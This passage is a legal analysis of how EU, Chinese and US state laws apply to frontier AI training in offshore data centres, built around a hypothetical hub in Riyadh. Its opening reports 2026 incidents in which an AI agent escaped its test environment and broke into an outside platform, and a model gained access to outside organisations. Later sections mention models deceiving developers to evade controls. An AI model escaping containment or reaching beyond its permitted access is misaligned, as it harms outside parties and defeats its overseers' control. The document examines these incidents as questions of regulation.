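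Incidents in the summer of 2026 led to a dispute over whether the Act applies to testing. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes an unnamed Commission official who told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing.

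The official's position would in effect add a second trigger, based on harm in the Union instead of entry to its market. Such harm is a defensible ground for jurisdiction under international law, but the Act does not include it for models. The nearest support is a sentence in Article 2(8) that keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act's scope. The Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which poorly fits an agent that escaped by accident.

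The difference could be large for an offshore run. OpenAI and Anthropic already have models on the Union market, so the Commission can argue that the incidents revealed failures in how existing providers manage risk. If a developer with no European business trained a model in Riyadh, and the model broke out of the hub and damaged a server in Paris, France could prosecute whoever was responsible under its ordinary computer crime law. But to use the AI Act, the Commission would have to show that a company with no European customers was a provider, and it would probably fail on the present text.

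### Would a hub under French law be part of the Union market?

A hub could also have an EU member state as its guest. Given the Emirati agreements with France and Italy, this may happen in Abu Dhabi before Riyadh. If France and Saudi Arabia agreed to an Extended Hub governed by French law, a developer could train a model there and supply it to a logistics company that has machines in the same hub and uses the model only to run warehouses in Saudi Arabia. Would the developer have placed the model on the Union market?

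There is a reasonable argument that it has. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so a hub that admits French law presumably admits the AI Act too. The EU's Court of Justice has also applied Union law outside the member states' territory. In *Boukhalfa* (1996), it held that a Belgian employee of the German embassy in Algiers could rely on the EU ban on nationality discrimination, to the extent that German law governed the employment. In *Salemink* (2012), it treated work on a gas platform on the Dutch continental shelf as work in the Netherlands. One could argue from these cases that Union law applies wherever a member state exercises authority.

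Even if the AI Act is part of the law inside the hub, Article 2(1)(a) still covers only models that someone places on the market in the Union, and applying the Act in the hub does not make the hub part of that market. A territory can belong to a member state and still be outside the EU's internal market, as Greenland, which is part of the Danish realm, and New Caledonia, which is French, both are. If French sovereignty does not bring New Caledonia into the Union market, it is hard to see how an agreement about a data centre could bring in part of Riyadh.

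The two court cases also differ from this one because they protected workers whose jobs had a close link to a member state, and neither concerned where a market ends. *Salemink* relied on the sovereign rights that international law gives a coastal state over its continental shelf. France would have no comparable rights in Riyadh, only the permissions in its agreement with Saudi Arabia, and the Saudi draft preserves Saudi sovereignty.

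The argument against is stronger, so supply that begins and ends inside the hub is probably not supply on the Union market. France could try to change this by passing a law that treats the hub as Union territory, but it cannot enlarge the Union by treaty with Saudi Arabia. Enforcement would also be awkward, because the AI Act gives the Commission, not national authorities, the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and the Commission would not be a party to the agreement.

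None of this matters if the logistics company also uses the model from an office in Marseille, because the developer would then be supplying a customer in the Union, wherever the data centre is.

### Copyright: an attempt to regulate training abroad

Copyright is the only area in which the Act explicitly addresses training outside the Union. Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them, unless the rights holder has opted out, for instance through a machine-readable notice on a website. Under Recital 106, any provider placing a model on the Union market should comply with the Article 53 duty wherever the copying took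 place.

The hub outside Riyadh shows how this could conflict with the law that governs a data zone. Singapore's copyright statute allows copying for computational data analysis, including commercial training, and gives authors no opt-out. If Singaporean law governs the data in the hub, the developer may lawfully copy a French news site that has opted out. But under recital 106, the developer should not have copied the site if it wants to sell the model in France.

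Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, objects to this, arguing that copyright is territorial, meaning that the law of the place where someone copies a work decides whether the copying was lawful. The AI Act is also a public product-safety law that regulators enforce, while copyright gives private owners rights that they enforce themselves. Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, does not mention copyright. Quintais argues that this leaves developers unsure whether they may release a model in Europe after training it abroad in full compliance with local law. Meta and Google, which have an interest in the answer, supported the research, though the paper states that Quintais worked in academic independence.

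The text also gives this objection some support. Recitals help to interpret an EU law but cannot create duties that its articles do not contain. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with *Union* copyright law, which does not normally govern copying in Riyadh. On a narrow reading, a developer could respect opt-outs for copying it does in Europe, ignore them in the hub and still have an adequate policy.

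The usual reply is that the Act sets a condition for selling in Europe and does not make copying in Riyadh an infringement. A developer that dislikes the condition can sell elsewhere. Under Recital 106, the purpose is to stop companies from gaining an advantage on the Union market by training where copyright standards are lower. The Court of Justice accepted a similar arrangement in 2011, when American airlines challenged the EU's emissions trading scheme, which counted emissions from the whole of a flight, including the part over the United States or the high seas. The Court upheld the scheme because it applied only to flights that took off or landed in the EU.

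The reply seems right that the EU has the power to set such a condition, but it is less convincing on what Article 53 currently requires. The narrow reading also has a serious drawback. Many of the largest developers train mostly outside the Union, so a duty limited to copying in Europe would leave out much of what concerned the legislature. A court would probably give the recital some weight for that reason. Even then, the Commission could act against a developer that breached the duty, but the French news site would still have to sue under the law of the place where the copying happened.

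Timing is also a problem here, because a developer has to respect opt-outs when it collects the data, possibly before it has thought about Europe, and it cannot easily remove one website's influence from finished weights. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, the Commission does not demand retraining where that would be impossible or disproportionate, and providers have until August 2027 to comply. A model that comes out of the Riyadh cluster now gets neither concession. A developer that might later want European customers would be sensible to respect the opt-outs from the start, even if the hub's law allows it to ignore them.

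### Enforcement since August 2026

The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the wording of Article 2(1)(a) or the definition of placing on the market. It mainly postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems and added two prohibited practices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent explainer, concludes that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force, which would include the duties on general-purpose models.

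Those duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business press, lists the new powers by article: the Commission can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate models (92), order corrective measures (93) and impose fines (101). It can also restrict a model's availability in the Union or have it withdrawn. This last power may be the most useful against an offshore developer because the Commission can use it without cooperation from the country where the model was trained, although it cannot stop the training itself.

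Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so the €15 million figure matters only for providers with turnover below €500 million. Article 101 refers to the provider's own turnover, so a Singaporean subsidiary with no revenue that trained the model and sold it in Europe might argue for the €15 million ceiling. The Commission would no doubt answer that the parent was the real provider.

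The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had only 36 people in its evaluation unit when the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office still moved quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the requests as less simple than their title. They went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to remarks by the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reported by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, and one security question was whether models run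 in environments they cannot break out of.

That question is relevant to a hub, where the environment would be a set of machines in Riyadh. The Commission can ask it of any provider with a model on the Union market.

OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer incidents after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission does not appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model so far.

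People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption. If the Commission adopts that theory and the EU courts uphold it, companies that already sell models in Europe would have to manage the risks of their next model while training it, whether in Riyadh or anywhere else. A company with nothing on the Union market could still argue that the Act does not apply to it.

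## China's filing rules: duties that begin with service to the Chinese public

China's main rules on generative AI also depend on who uses a model, whatever country its chips are in. A company that trained a very large model in Shanghai and let only its own engineers use it would have no duties under these rules. If the company trained a much smaller model in Riyadh and put it in a chatbot for Chinese users, it would have to file the model with the government.

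### The Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the rules in July 2023. The rules, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect that August. Article 2 covers the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China, if those services generate text, images, audio, video or other content. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public.

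Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI to provide these services, including through an API. Training a model does not by itself make anyone a provider. The law firm Covington says on its blog, Inside Privacy, that the definition could cover both the company that developed a model and the company that offers it to Chinese consumers. If a developer in Riyadh sells API access to an app company in Shanghai, both may therefore have duties.

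The Measures contain no compute threshold, so the size of a training run does not affect whether they apply. They do regulate some training practices. Under Article 7, providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and work to improve data quality. Article 8 requires clear rules and spot checks when people label data by hand. Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors.

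These articles apply equally to training in China and abroad, but only if the developer is a provider. As with the EU's copyright duty, a company that decides late to enter the market may have duties concerning data it chose months earlier.

A widely circulated translation of the April 2023 draft treated research and development as a trigger separate from public service. On that reading, the rules would have covered a training run in Shanghai even if nobody outside the company used the model. Sun and Zeng argued in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that this was a misreading and that the draft required service to the public in every case. The exemption in the final Article 2 settled the question by making service to the public a requirement.

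### What a filing requires, and when

Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. The Measures do not define the phrase. Inside Privacy suggests, based on other Chinese rules, that it could include forums, blogs, chat rooms and short-video services. A general chatbot open to anyone would probably fall into that category. The draft had required an assessment for every generative AI service. Sun and Zeng report that seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting the requirement to services with these properties, as the final text does.

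JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026* describes a dual-filing process for domestic developers. One filing covers the algorithm, under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The company enters its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment report in an online system within ten working days of starting the service. The other filing covers the generative AI service. The company sends the provincial office of the CAC a security assessment report, its user agreement, its data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office then passes the file to Beijing.

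A national standards committee published technical guidelines for the assessment, TC260-003, in February 2024. The developer has to check each source before collecting data from it, and should leave out any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. Reviewers then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data, and 96% must pass. They also ask the finished model at least 1,000 questions, and 90% of its answers must be acceptable.

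Article 17 gives no deadline for the assessment. The 2023 draft required it before launch, and companies generally still complete the second filing before opening a chatbot to the Chinese public. The source checks should come before training, the tests require a finished model, and the filing comes shortly before release. If later retraining changes the information the provider filed, the provider may have to update the filing, since Article 17 also covers modifications.

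A Chinese company training in Malaysia for the home market would therefore be wise to apply the 5% rule from the start. But it does not have to tell the CAC that the run has begun, and it does not breach the Measures if it abandons the model. In practice, the CAC has more influence over these runs than the written rules give it, because approval depends in effect on localised data, algorithms and models, according to JD Supra. A company that expects the CAC to object to an offshore run may decide to train at home.

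### Three developers

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model in Malaysia and uses it for a chatbot in China. The Measures apply once the chatbot opens to the public. The company has to make both filings and answer questions about its training data, just as it would if it had trained the model in Hangzhou. Renting the machines through a Malaysian subsidiary would not change these duties, because they are triggered by offering the service to the public in China.

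If the company offers the same model only to customers in Brazil and Indonesia, the Measures do not apply, because they do not depend on the company's nationality. This would be true even if the company ran the service from servers in Hangzhou, as long as the mainland public could not use it. The company's own staff could still use the model internally. It would be sensible for the company to refuse registrations from mainland phone numbers, since a few thousand Chinese users might be enough to bring the service under Article 2.

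The third developer is an American company whose chatbot people in China can reach. Sun and Zeng concluded from the draft Measures that the rules would cover any service the public in China could access, wherever it came from. Under Article 20 of the final Measures, if a service from abroad does not comply with Chinese law, the CAC must notify the relevant bodies to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" against it. In practice, Chinese network operators can block the service. Inside Privacy notes that Article 20 does not let regulators audit a foreign provider. Regulators can end the provider's access to the Chinese market, but this would not affect a training run in Riyadh.

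Digital Policy Alert's *China* translates Article 20 as covering only foreign services offered to the public in China, while AGORA's translation covers any generative AI service from outside the mainland. The Chinese text refers to services provided from abroad into the territory and does not repeat the word "public". A literal reading might let the CAC block a foreign API that a single Chinese bank uses internally. It seems more sensible to read Article 20 together with Article 2, which leaves such private use outside the Measures, although the bank's supplier could still break some other Chinese law.

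A Saudi hub under Chinese law would probably not change any of these answers. The Measures cover services to the public in the mainland. The usual Chinese term for that area excludes even Hong Kong and Macau, which are part of China, so it is even less likely to include a data center in Riyadh. If China became a guest state, its data rules might apply in the hub, but a developer who trained a model there and kept it from mainland users would still have nothing to file.

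### Who counts as "the public"?

The Measures do not define "the public", and Sun and Zeng raised four cases that the draft left open. A company might license a model to one Chinese firm for in-house use, open it only to certain public institutions, adapt it separately for each client, or publish it for anyone to download.

The final exemption probably covers in-house use, since it applies to companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public. The two middle cases are less clear. A model that only hospital staff can use does not seem to be a public service, but it would become one if the hospital gave it to patients. A developer with 10,000 business clients might argue that it serves each one privately, but if any business can sign up, the CAC could reasonably regard those clients as the public. Inside Privacy expects case-by-case decisions and warns that a broad reading could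 blur the exemption for companies.

Downloadable models matter most for offshore training. A developer that trains in Malaysia and publishes the weights is not itself running a service that generates content for people. The more natural reading is that the provider is whoever runs the model for Chinese users. But Article 22 includes services provided through "other means", which gives the CAC some room to disagree. In the EU, by contrast, publishing the weights can itself place the model on the market.

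### Alibaba and ByteDance in Southeast Asia

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which makes Doubao, were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. The article, which also appeared in The Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), cited two people with direct knowledge of the matter. They said offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China. Neither company responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

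Chinese companies typically leased data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and operated, many of them with advanced Nvidia chips. One Singapore-based operator described the practice as "all legally compliant". The article explained why the practice complied with US export rules at the time but dealt with Chinese law only briefly. It did not link particular versions of Qwen or Doubao to particular data centres or give the size of the runs, so it does not establish how much of either model's training took place abroad. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, was training in China, partly on Nvidia chips it had bought before the US bans.

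The most direct Chinese constraint was on moving data abroad. Industry insiders told the newspaper that Chinese technology companies could not take private data out of the country, so they had to fine-tune models on a local client's data in China. General pre-training could still take place in Malaysia or Singapore.

Both companies also offer their models to the public in China, and that is what brings in the Interim Measures.

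| Chinese rule in 2025 | Did it apply to the offshore training? | Did it apply to the later service in China? |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and security assessment (Article 17) | No | Yes |
| Training-data duties (Article 7) | Only for models later offered to the Chinese public | Yes |
| Data export rules | Yes, to personal or "important" data sent from China | Only if the service sent such data abroad |
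| Technology export catalogue | Perhaps, for listed technology sent from China | No |

If either company had trained a model in Malaysia purely for foreign customers, the first two rows would not apply. China would then have had authority over what the company sent to the data centre, but not over the training run itself.

### Data that leaves China for a training run

Three statutes govern data leaving China: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Cory (2026) described China's data governance system as the most elaborate in the world. Companies can export some private data by going through a government security assessment, filing a standard contract with the foreign recipient or obtaining certification. The Beijing Municipal Commerce Bureau's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）*, a set of trial rules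 for the city's free-trade zone, sorts data by which of these routes applies.

Under national rules from March 2024, a company needs the security assessment to export any "important data", which covers data whose misuse could harm national security or the public interest. It also needs one if, within a year, it exports ordinary personal information about more than a million people or sensitive personal information about more than 10,000. A contract or certification is enough for smaller exports of personal information, and most companies need neither to export ordinary information about fewer than 100,000 people.

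A large collection of Chinese web pages could easily name more than a million people, so a company that gathers the pages in Hangzhou and sends them to Malaysia may need the CAC's approval before training starts. The rule also covers data carried on physical drives. Asia Times recounts a Wall Street Journal report from June 2025 that four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 servers to process it. The newspaper said the trip did not appear to break any law, but its legality under the Chinese rules would depend on what was on the drives.

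The company could instead collect the pages from a server in Malaysia, which would make it less clear that anyone had exported data. China's Personal Information Protection Law still applies abroad when a company handles information about people in China to offer them products or services, so a training run in Malaysia for a chatbot offered in China could be covered. A run for foreign customers probably would not be, unless the company was also analysing the behaviour of people in China.

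### Technology exports and the October 2026 proposal

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. It already included some AI, such as personalised recommendation, but not large models as a class. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version.

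One part of the proposal took effect immediately. MOFCOM's official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires exporters to register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing technology from China for use abroad, or passing control of it to a foreign owner. The duty also covers exports already under way. Registration gives the government the parties' names, the destination and the intended use, but it is not a licence.

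For the permanent controls, the commerce ministry's central test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to another country. According to the ministry's answers to reporters in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use the model through an API, website or app would not. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) noted that this could allow DeepSeek and Alibaba to keep expanding internationally.

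Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported some of the numerical criteria in a commentary on the proposal, including more than 10^26 computational operations, more than 2 trillion parameters and performance among the world's top ten models. The account also said the government would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal category, and restrict exports of those trained on important data, whatever their size.

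The proposal is relatively lenient on offshore training. Chinese companies would get an automatic licence to send technology to computing centres they have built and run themselves abroad. The ministry says this would in effect let the export go ahead as soon as the company reports it. Joint research using foreign resources would get the same treatment. But the Financial Times described companies leasing data centres from foreign owners, and those companies did not build the centres they lease. A company that sends a restricted model to a rented cluster in Riyadh for further training might therefore need an ordinary licence, unless the ministry accepts that the company has enough control over the rented machines.

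The ministry's test is harder to apply to models trained from scratch abroad. If a Hangzhou company trains a model with more than 10^26 operations on the Riyadh cluster, the finished weights have never been in China. Under the test, the company has probably not exported the model, though it may have exported the training code or other know-how. If it had trained an identical model in Shanghai, it would need a licence before installing it on a German customer's servers. The controls could therefore encourage Chinese developers to train abroad.

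The ministry could answer that the model embodies Chinese technology because engineers in Hangzhou designed it and managed the run remotely. That argument might succeed. Earlier in 2026, Beijing ordered Meta to reverse its purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up that had moved its operations abroad, according to Nation Thailand. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reported that the authorities had investigated Manus and several other start-ups for possible export violations. State Council rules in force since 1 July also require companies to get approval before exporting restricted technology or related data, and allow the government to undo completed foreign deals on national security grounds.

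Whether the rule applies may also depend on how the company organises the run. If the parent in Hangzhou operates the rented machines itself, it has arguably not licensed its technology to anyone. If it first licenses the training code to a new Singaporean subsidiary, that looks like a transaction it must register. A foreign subsidiary can therefore bring a Chinese developer under a rule, whereas a developer in a Virtual Hub could use one to avoid a law it disliked.

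China does not appear to have prohibited overseas training in 2026, but it has made some arrangements harder. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad. They can still manage an overseas cluster from Hangzhou, but a trip like the one to Kuala Lumpur would be harder to arrange. The more direct restriction came from the United States, which in November limited remote access to computing in third-country data centres, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba warned that the rules could affect its data-centre expansion.

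### The Cybersecurity Law and a future AI law

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 2026. According to Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, the amendments put provisions on safe AI development into a Chinese statute for the first time. These provisions commit the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to improving risk monitoring, but do not require developers to report a training run. The law mainly covers networks inside mainland China, so a cluster in Malaysia normally falls outside it. However, the amendments widened the government's power to pursue people abroad who endanger China's cybersecurity, which could matter if a model escaped from an offshore data centre and attacked Chinese systems.

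A general AI law would have more effect on offshore training, but its contents are still uncertain, and there does not seem to be a public draft. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that members of the National People's Congress proposed such a law in June 2025, with a system for classifying AI risks and clearer legal obligations. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's report "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'".

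The reference to the whole life cycle suggests that some duties could begin during training, before any service exists. Whether they would apply to a run in Malaysia or Riyadh depends on how the legislature defines the law's scope. If the legislature keeps the test in the Interim Measures, the law would not cover a Chinese company training a model abroad for foreign users. If the law instead covers models that Chinese companies develop anywhere, it would apply to frontier training based on the developer's nationality. The government has good reason to consider this because China's largest developers already train abroad, but it would also be regulating companies that it wants to compete in foreign markets.

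## California, New York and Illinois: duties that attach to the developer

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies because of what they train, whether or not they offer the model to anyone. A San Francisco company that books the Riyadh cluster for two months has duties under SB 53 from the first day of the run. New York and Illinois have since copied most of the statute, but New York added a territorial limit that SB 53 doesn't have.

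### Who is a frontier developer

Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the law covers developers who intend to use that much. The Riyadh cluster would take 33 days to pass the threshold, so a developer planning a two-month run there would come under the law about a month before its model passed it. Courts avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless, and the words about intention would have no effect if the law applied only once a model "was trained" with that much computation, as the definition of a frontier model could suggest. Illinois left out the words about intention, so a developer there has a better argument that its duties start only on day 33.

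The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It is less clear what happens when a company downloads someone else's frontier model and fine-tunes it in Riyadh for a week. The modified model took more than 10^26 operations to train, but another company performed nearly all of them. Since the definition of a developer refers to computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", the company that fine-tuned the model is probably not a frontier developer.

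A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parents, subsidiaries and sister companies. This closes the gap that a Singaporean subsidiary could have used under the 2024 federal proposal, because the subsidiary would itself be a frontier developer and its American parent's revenue would make it a large one. If the parent ordered the run, it arguably "initiated" the training and has duties of its own. A new company with $10 billion from investors and no sales would not be large, because investment is not revenue. However, a Saudi start-up with no sales might be large if the fund that controls it also controls a bank, since the bank's revenue would count toward the threshold.

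No clause in SB 53 limits the law's scope by where training takes place or where the developer is based. The statute mentions California in its findings and in provisions on state agencies, but never as a condition for the developer's duties. Its definition of "deploy", making a model available to a third party for use, does not require the third party to be in California. Read literally, SB 53 would require a Saudi company that trains and sells only in Riyadh to publish reports. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended that, so the practical limits have to come from general rules about how far a state's law can reach.

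### Duties before and after release

| When the duty applies | What SB 53 requires | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the run | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large developers |
| From the start of the run | Protect whistleblowers; make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers |
| After a critical safety incident | Report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers |
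| At or before release | Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones |

Most of the duties therefore apply before anyone outside the company can use the model. Large developers also have to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The framework is the most important of these duties for an offshore run. It must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces their risks, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights from theft. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

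SB 53 lets the company decide most of what its framework says but requires it to comply with what it has written. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting developers to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to check it. If the San Francisco company's framework commits it to safety tests at set points during training, it must perform those tests in Riyadh. If the framework commits it to tests only before release, SB 53 does not require any during the run. But the company cannot leave the Riyadh model out of the framework, because the framework must apply to all its frontier models.

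SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a full shutdown capability before initial training began. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these pre-training requirements among the controversial provisions that the legislature dropped. As a result, the company does not need California's permission to start the Riyadh run and does not have to tell the state that the run has begun.

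The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer also summarizes its risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators were involved. Giving the weights to a contractor in Riyadh mainly for development or testing does not count as deployment, so it does not require a report.

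California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model qualify only if they result in death or bodily injury. The other two categories are harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. If a model broke out of the hub and damaged a company's servers without hurting anyone, the developer might have nothing to report to California unless the model had also deceived it in this way.

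Two provisions of SB 53 are awkward to apply to a foreign data centre. A developer must send the 24-hour report to an "appropriate" authority with jurisdiction, which for an emergency in Riyadh could be the Saudi police instead of anyone in California. The statute also lets a developer redact published documents to comply with federal or state law, but does not mention foreign law. A developer in a hub under Singaporean law could not withhold information merely because a Singaporean secrecy rule required it, although it could often rely on the exceptions for trade secrets and cybersecurity.

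Only large developers face SB 53's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. The state attorney general has to seek them in court. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the two-month run would cost about $150 million, so one maximum fine would add less than 1%. The penalties alone are unlikely to change where a company trains. Smaller frontier developers also have reporting duties. The chapter sets no penalty for ignoring them, but the attorney general might try to use California's general unfair competition law.

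### How New York and Illinois differ

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws share definitions and duties, which makes compliance fairly simple for a company subject to all three, but they differ more in territorial scope.

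New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amendment that rewrote it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The scope clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York ...".

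MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* treats this clause as a limit that California's law lacks. Before the amendment, lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright described the same territorial wording as "casting a wide jurisdictional net", in a piece summarised by PYMNTS. Both readings are right, because the clause limits which models the Act covers, but "in part" is broad. If two engineers in Manhattan adjust the settings of the Riyadh run, the developer has arguably developed the model partly in New York. If all the staff work in San Francisco and the company never makes the model available in New York, the RAISE Act does not apply to that model but SB 53 does.

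Large developers also need a current disclosure statement on file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York. This is the closest New York comes to requiring notice before training, but the statement identifies the company, its offices, main owners and contacts, and does not have to mention a planned training run. A new office in New York's financial regulator administers the Act and can consider additional reporting requirements, so it might later ask about training locations.

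The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and it was signed on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Act's disclosure statement requirement is much like New York's and applies only to companies active at least partly in Illinois. Its requirements for the framework, incident reports and audits have no such limit.

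| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Territorial limit | None | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Only for the disclosure statement |
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
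| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

The sources differ slightly on how much of SB 315 begins in 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions the disclosure statement and whistleblower rules. But the sections on incident reports and transparency reports give no later starting date, so those duties also seem to begin in January 2027.

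Illinois's main addition is an annual audit. A large developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which might include security records from Riyadh, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises. The developer must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report.

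All three laws can apply to a model with no outside users. California and Illinois do not define a developer by whether local users can access its models, and in New York a model can qualify because someone developed it there. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the new law covers any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. That is a sensible prediction of whom the states will pursue, but it does not quite match the statutes.

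### Does the presumption against extraterritoriality exclude a run in Riyadh?

American courts presume that a legislature means to regulate only conduct inside its borders unless it indicates otherwise. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court applied this presumption in a case about Oracle instructors who lived in other states and travelled to train customers. California's overtime law protected them on full days they worked in California. But the state's unfair competition law did not cover overtime they had worked elsewhere, even though Oracle had decided in California not to pay it.

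*Sullivan* appears to help the San Francisco company keep its training in Riyadh outside SB 53, because the statute doesn't mention foreign training and decisions made in San Francisco may not be enough to bring that work under a California statute. But SB 53 mostly regulates paperwork. The company writes its framework, publishes its reports and contacts the state from California, so a court can enforce those duties without applying California law to anything in Saudi Arabia. The overseas run matters only because it makes the company a frontier developer.

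This is harder to say about the duty to follow the framework. Suppose a company promises strict access controls in its framework and its staff in Riyadh ignore them. The breach takes place in Saudi Arabia, which looks more like the overtime in *Sullivan*. California would answer that the presumption lets it infer a wider scope from the law's purpose. SB 53 addresses unreleased weights, loss of control and incidents that could kill people anywhere, and many of the largest training clusters are in states such as Texas and Tennessee. If the law covered only computation in California, it would miss much of the training it was written for. California's argument seems better, though no appellate court appears to have considered it.

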